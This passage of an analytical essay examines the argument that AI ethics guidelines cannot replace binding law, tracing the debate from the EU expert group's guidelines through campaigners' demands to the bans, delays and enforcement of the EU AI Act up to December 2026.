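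Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the ethics guidelines in time. The ethics work therefore delayed the legal work, which benefited companies that wanted no new laws, but the immediate cause was the Commission's nine-month deadline. In June 2019, less than three months after publishing the guidelines, the same group recommended exploring binding rules for its "critical concerns". For AI with a significant impact on people's lives, it raised the possibility of mandatory auditability and oversight in advance. Pachl thought the recommendations on regulation had ended up "rather watered-down", but they are still hard to reconcile with a plan to prevent legislation altogether.

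Ochigame's article contains evidence for a third explanation, that efforts to promote AI ethics drifted from their original aims. In early 2019 Ito discussed with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and of the Partnership on AI, how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort. Both claimed that they had started with nobler intentions, though they had an interest in remembering it that way, and Ito wrote that the partnership was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". The technologist Robin Berjon uses "ethicswishing" for a related failing, in which people sincerely believe that a commitment to ethics and an understanding of technology equip them well enough.

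Leufer could drop the accusation of ethics washing and keep the rest of his argument, because he concludes that guidelines will not suffice "no matter how well intentioned".

It is harder for him to say who believed that guidelines would suffice. The High-Level Expert Group, which did not, made compliance with the law the first of three components of trustworthy AI and wrote that it did not intend its guidelines to replace or deter regulation. Critics deserve some credit for this clarity. Many people who commented on the draft had complained that it confused ethics with law, and the group set up a small legal task force to fix the problem. Even Google's white paper relied on existing rules as well as self-regulation. DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws.

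Leufer's opponents, then, held that guidelines and existing law together are enough. That view is much more defensible than the belief in his title. To refute it, he would have to show which harmful uses existing law doesn't cover, and he doesn't do so in the entry. He had recognized the need for this in April 2019, when he and Fanny Hidvégi, who represented Access Now in the expert group, called on the Commission to map the laws that already applied to AI and identify the gaps.

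### The case for guidelines

That post, Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, also contains one of the better arguments for guidelines. Hidvégi and Leufer complained that industry made up a majority of the group (it was half) and said the group's guidelines could only be a first step. But the group had derived its principles from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Hidvégi and Leufer thought this should make the later move from voluntary adherence to regulation "more straightforward", since legislators would start from rights the EU already recognised.

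Wagner had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the Commission's plans. He asked why the Commission, if it wanted AI to respect fundamental rights, didn't simply call for those rights to be implemented. He feared that non-binding guidelines would turn legal rights into "potential" rights, with no recourse for anyone whose rights a company ignored. *Against Ethical AI* (2019) similarly warns that guidelines risk diluting rights in practice. Both sides could be right, because legislators may take useful vocabulary from guidelines even while companies treat their contents as optional.

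Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies use the word "ethics" to support deregulation, but argues that their critics often trivialise moral philosophy by equating it with ethics boards and self-governance schemes. She calls this ethics bashing. These critics see philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour, an alternative to political organising, or ivory-tower talk. Bietti sees it as a way to examine which policies are right, and argues that it does not favour self-regulation over law.

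Leufer mostly avoids this mistake. He limits his subject to guidelines as a form of governance and lists Bietti's paper among his resources. But he sometimes writes as if human rights were an alternative to ethics, even though his deontological defence of them is itself an ethical argument. His judgement that Clearview AI's product "simply shouldn't exist" is also moral philosophy. Green (2021) more accurately describes the dispute as one over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it.

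Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes much further than Leufer. He calls AI principles meaningless because people disagree about their key terms, isolated because the industry and computing degrees largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. One declaration, for example, promises to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but information technology that helps people communicate also adds to the carbon emissions that harm other species. In interviews Munn cites from five companies developing AI, every participant agreed that ethics was important, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. He also argues that work on principles diverts people and money from more useful activities such as auditing.

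The philosopher Björn Lundgren replied that Munn had cherry-picked bad guidelines. He agreed that principles alone give too little guidance, but said some guidelines add detailed requirements, and the set he relies on most has over 70. A guideline can leave the definition of fairness open and require developers to choose a measure that suits the use, apply it and disclose their choice. A non-specialist can then check that they did. This is a good partial answer to the problem of two firms that are "fair" in conflicting ways, since outsiders can at least criticise a choice they can see. Other requirements in the same set would be much harder to check, such as establishing a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior". Lundgren also does not really address the interview findings, because a requirement can be well written without anyone following it.

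Lundgren concedes that guidelines are toothless in isolation, but he blames the lack of enforcement around them and would add it. He suggests that companies could make legally binding announcements that they follow particular guidelines. He also points to the CE mark, with which manufacturers themselves certify that their products meet EU standards. This is an awkward example for a defender of voluntary rules, because EU law requires the mark on many products and authorities can take non-compliant ones off the market. It shows that self-certification can work inside binding regulation, a point Leufer could readily accept. None of the three writers thinks that voluntary guidelines can govern AI by themselves, but Munn and Lundgren disagree about whether guidelines are worth the effort.

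Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, argues that some criticisms of AI ethics are misplaced because critics judge one kind by the goals of another. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), an essay on the blog Biopolitical Philosophy, sides with the critics. It claims that companies typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project, and refuse any change that would slow development or reduce profits. Showing that this is typical would require evidence from inside many companies, and the safeguards that Anthropic built under its own policy fit the description badly.

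In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026), who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, takes a position between these views. He compares ethics washing to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. But he rejects the idea that ethics must always oppose AI, and he thinks that people who blame the technology are often excusing themselves, since they built it and choose to use it.

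### Courts weigh interests too

Leufer prefers human rights law to guidelines partly because it starts from harms that no benefit can justify. He and Hidvégi wrote in their 2019 post that human rights command respect "in all circumstances". That is true of a few rights, such as freedom from torture, but not of privacy, free expression or freedom of assembly, the rights that AI surveillance most often threatens. Article 52 of the EU Charter lets a government limit these rights if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact, and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. To decide whether a limit is proportionate, a court has to weigh the benefit against the harm.

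In August 2020, for example, two weeks after the AI Myths site went live, the Court of Appeal ruled in the British case *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that the force's use of live facial recognition in public places was unlawful. The main reason was that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. But the judges rejected the argument that the use was disproportionate, because they considered the potential benefits great and the effect on the man who brought the case very small. A police force with clearer rules could therefore continue a practice that Leufer wants governments to prohibit.

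Weighing by a court still differs from weighing by Google, because the government has to justify the interference and show that a less intrusive measure would not work, and an independent judge decides. These advantages come from procedure and enforcement. Leufer draws too sharp a contrast between utilitarian guidelines and deontological rights, and human rights law will not necessarily produce the red lines he wants unless legislators enact them.

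Leufer concedes two other objections. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong has argued that respect for cultural pluralism poses a serious challenge to the human rights framework. A government might, for instance, excuse mass surveillance by saying its culture values privacy less than Europe's does. Wong still thinks the framework can accommodate cultural differences. Leufer reports this without explaining how, which matters because prohibitions need more agreement than vague principles do. A government can sign up to "fairness" and interpret it locally, but it can't do that with a ban on citizen scoring.

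The second objection comes from E. Tendayi Achiume, the UN rapporteur whose call for a moratorium on surveillance technology Leufer takes as his model. She has criticised the "general marginality of racial equality" within the global human rights agenda. This is a problem for Leufer because racial discrimination is among the harms he most wants the human rights framework to prevent. Achiume also believes that the framework can improve, and she acted on that belief by basing her case for bans on its prohibition of racial discrimination. The judges in *Bridges* found that the police had never properly checked whether their software was biased by race or sex, but they based this finding on British equality legislation rather than the European Convention on Human Rights.

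## Did the argument shape the EU AI Act?

The AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, does several things that Leufer asked for in the AI Myths entry. It bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for other risky uses, and lets authorities fine companies that break the rules. It came into force in August 2024, four years after his site went live, and he and Access Now campaigned over its contents throughout that time. Their campaign probably affected which uses the Act bans, but the EU planned to legislate before the site launched.

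### A law already on the way

Brussels was already debating AI regulation when Leufer joined the argument. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for president of the European Commission, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. Her promise carried weight because only the Commission can propose EU laws. A draft of the Commission's White Paper on AI leaked in mid-January 2020. It contained three main regulatory options, including a voluntary label, according to Gasparotti and Harta (2020), in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*. On 23 July, six days before the AI Myths site launched, the Commission published four options, ranging from the status quo to binding rules for all AI, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020).

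Access Now had responded to the White Paper in June, while Leufer was still a fellow there. Its response, *Trust and excellence*, complained that the Commission wanted more use of AI without clearly showing why. It asked for bans on eight uses and a mandatory human rights impact assessment of every other application, in business as well as government. Whoever built or deployed a system would have to show that it did not violate human rights. Access Now also wanted public registers, because people cannot challenge a system they don't know exists.

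Access Now also used the Trustworthy AI guidelines, which it considered inadequate, to criticise the institution that had commissioned them. Arguing for higher scientific standards, it quoted the guidelines' requirement that systems be reliable and pointed out that the EU had funded an AI "lie detector".

### Fourteen governments for soft law

Later in 2020, Denmark and 13 other EU member states made the opposing case in *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. The signatories included France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, but not Germany or Italy. They feared that burdensome requirements would hinder innovation, and argued that soft law would let governments learn about a fast-changing technology before setting fixed rules for it. They proposed a voluntary European label to show buyers which products to trust. The label would give companies a commercial reason to do more than the law required,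 and let European firms market themselves as the trustworthy alternative.

These governments also considered guidelines insufficient on their own. They described soft law as a supplement to existing legislation, and they accepted new legislation for risks that existing law did not cover, as long as high-risk AI remained "the exception rather than the rule". In November, the industry association DigitalEurope (2020) cited the paper in support of limiting new rules to high-risk uses.

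A label can work well when the buyer is also the person at risk, but it does much less for someone whose face a police camera scans, because the police are the buyer and may want the features that worry everyone else. In *Attention EU regulators*, Chander and Jakubowska give the example of a person who avoids a protest because the city uses live facial recognition. That person has lost something but would struggle to prove or quantify the loss.

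### Parliament's ethics report

Chander and Jakubowska worked for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and published their post jointly with Access Now on 21 October 2020. They made essentially the same argument as the AI Myths entry, that soft law, voluntary certification and self-regulation cannot contain the risks of AI. They criticised the 14 governments and a report on AI ethics that the European Parliament had adopted the day before by 559 votes to 44. They said the report assumed that ethics principles would be sufficient, failed to propose a legislative framework, and drew "absolutely no red lines".

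The first two accusations are wrong. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) said that ethical principles are "only efficient where they are also enshrined in law" and that guidance like the High-Level Expert Group's "cannot ensure that developers, deployers and users act fairly". Parliament can't propose EU laws itself, so it annexed a full draft regulation "on ethical principles" and asked the Commission to propose one like it. National authorities would have checked every high-risk system for compliance and monitored it afterwards, and people harmed by a breach would have had a right to seek redress. These compliance checks would have been stricter than those in the eventual AI Act, which lets most makers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

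The third accusation is mostly fair. The draft regulation had no list of prohibited uses, although elsewhere in the report Parliament repeated its call for an international ban on weapons that strike without meaningful human control. The draft would have let only public authorities use biometric identification in public places, which ruled out shops and stadiums. But the campaigners most wanted to stop government use, which the draft allowed under conditions.

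By late 2020, hardly anyone in this debate was defending ethics guidelines as a substitute for law. The main disagreements were over how much AI the law should cover and which uses it should prohibit.

### Why the Commission chose binding rules

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. In the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), it compared a voluntary option with several binding ones:

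- **Option 1:** a voluntary EU label
- **Option 2:** separate laws for particular sectors or problems
- **Option 3:** mandatory requirements for high-risk AI in all sectors
- **Option 3+:** the same requirements, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI
- **Option 4:** mandatory requirements for all AI

The label would have been voluntary but stronger than an ethics guideline, because any company that used it would have had to meet its requirements. This is close to Lundgren's idea of legally binding announcements and has the same weakness, since the makers of the most worrying systems could stay out.

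The Commission chose option 3+, reasoning that binding duties would protect safety and fundamental rights best if they applied only where serious violations were likely. Authorities could then concentrate their supervision, and most companies would face no new costs. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of the system's value. In effect, it agreed with the campaigners that the rules should be binding, and with the 14 governments about how much AI the rules should cover.

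### The campaign for more bans

The proposal contained four bans, on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. In November 2021, 115 organisations called on legislators to remove the exceptions for police and to add bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, some biometric categorisation (sorting people by traits inferred from their bodies), and profiling in immigration control. Access Now, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch were among the ten groups that drafted their statement, which appears in Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*.

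Leufer, by then a policy analyst at Access Now, urged lawmakers to use the statement to make the Act "a world-leading piece of legislation". His colleague Hidvégi said the organisation's priority was an effective law, not just any EU law on AI. In May 2022 the coalition turned its demands into draft amendments, and Access Now led or shared the drafting of those on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and biometric identification.

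They got part of what they wanted in the final Act. The table compares the eight bans Access Now proposed in June 2020 with Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices.

| Proposed ban | What Article 5 prohibits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public | Live identification by police, with exceptions for some searches, threats and serious crimes | Partly adopted |
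| AI alone deciding access to essential public services | Nothing directly | Rejected |
| Assessing emotion, behaviour or sensitive traits in essential services | Emotion recognition at work and in education; inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data | Partly adopted |
| Predicting behaviour, as in predictive policing | Predicting that a person will offend from profiling or personality alone | Partly adopted |
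| AI at borders, or tested on marginalised groups | Nothing specific | Rejected |
| Autonomous lethal weapons and other lethal targeting | Nothing; the Act excludes military uses | Rejected |
| General-purpose scoring of citizens | Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or penalties in unrelated areas of life | Adopted |
| Systems based on flawed science, such as reading emotion from faces | Emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly adopted |

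Lawmakers regulated some of the uses they had declined to ban. Many systems for border control and public benefits count as high-risk, so their makers will have to manage risks, keep records, check data for bias and make human oversight possible. A company that breaks one of the original bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 also covers practices that were not among the eight. One is building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the web, as Clearview AI, which Leufer used as an example, did. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities had each already fined Clearview €20 million under existing law in 2022.

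The campaigners were still disappointed. Leufer contributed to their joint assessment, AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). They welcomed the partial bans as a signal that the EU was prepared to draw red lines, but warned that the loopholes could make the remaining uses look legitimate. For example, employers may not use emotion recognition on staff, but police and migration authorities may use it on suspects and asylum seekers. Police may also run facial recognition on recorded footage, and the Act exempts systems used solely for national security. After industry lobbying, legislators added a filter that lets providers decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk.

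One of their complaints was that the Act paves the way to legalise some live facial recognition for the first time in the EU. That is a little too strong, because a country must pass its own law before its police can use the Act's exceptions, and it may keep stricter rules. But a government that wants the technology can now cite a list of purposes the EU has accepted.

### A voluntary code with duties behind it

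The Trustworthy AI guidelines appear in the Act as voluntary principles. Recital 27, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists the guidelines' seven main requirements and calls them non-binding. Article 95 encourages codes of conduct through which makers of lower-risk AI can choose to follow those principles or some of the rules for high-risk AI. A company that ignores such a code breaks no law, so Leufer's criticism of guidelines applies equally to this part of the Act.

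By contrast, the code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, describes one way to fulfil legal duties under the Act. The Commission published it in July 2025. Developers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

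Companies can refuse to sign the code, but the duties still apply to them. The first signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta signed nothing, so it must show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that it complies in some other way. No obligation remained after Google deleted its list of AI it would not build, whereas a company that left the code could still be fined for breaching the duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of turnover or €15 million.

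The code shares one weakness with the voluntary safety frameworks it draws on. Companies still propose their own limits on acceptable risk, although the AI Office can now challenge those limits.

### The position in December 2026

Much of the Act does not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a law called the digital omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and added a ninth ban. The dates below come from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

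| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
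| High-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance were not ready. These standards matter for Leufer's argument because the Act tells makers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data but does not say which error rates must be equal between groups. That leaves the choice between rival definitions of fairness largely to the people who write the standards. Leufer wanted human rights law and its institutions to settle such ambiguities, but a technical committee may do so instead. In their 2021 statement, the campaigners called the European standards organisations "opaque private bodies largely dominated by industry actors".

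A company that sells hiring software in Europe must obey data protection and discrimination law, as it had to in 2020, but does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models has begun. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The article, published on 2 December, mentions no fine. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, were further behind. Gao (2026) reports in *EU AI oversight enters the “substantive enforcement” stage* (in Chinese) that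 by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

### How much credit the campaign can claim

The Act does not cite the AI Myths site, and neither the October 2020 post nor the 2021 statement mentions the site by name. This doesn't rule out influence, since an official could have read the entry without leaving a record of it, but none has been shown. The entry's argument was also too common by 2020 to trace to one essay. A Council of Europe draft from that year, for instance, noted that AI had led to a very large number of ethical frameworks that nobody could enforce.

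The case that the wider campaign shaped the Act is stronger, though the campaign was probably one influence among several. Between the 2021 proposal and the final text, legislators added bans on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predicting individual crimes, each weaker than the coalition had asked for. The coalition also says it persuaded the EU institutions to require fundamental rights impact assessments. But the EU's data protection authorities had called for bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in June 2021, five months before the coalition's statement. Parliament had also asked for impact assessments by public authorities in the report that Chander and Jakubowska criticised.

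Companies also influenced the Act. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, Corporate Europe Observatory argues that years of pressure from American technology firms weakened the safety obligations and narrowed the definition of AI. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has a reason to emphasise the power of lobbyists, but the high-risk filter fits its account.

More recently, the Commission proposed in its omnibus to stop requiring companies to register AI systems in the EU database if the companies themselves had judged them not to be high-risk. Daniel Leufer's staff profile at Access Now lists a joint appeal from February 2026 that urged legislators to keep the requirement. They kept it but simplified the procedure. The timing is consistent with the appeal having influenced them, but again doesn't prove that it did.

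The ethics guidelines themselves are the clearest documented influence on the high-risk duties. In the memorandum with its 2021 proposal, the Commission wrote that it had derived the requirements for high-risk AI from the Trustworthy AI guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested. Burri's *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* also traces the proposal to earlier frameworks for ethical AI. Hidvégi and Leufer had expected something like this in their 2019 post.
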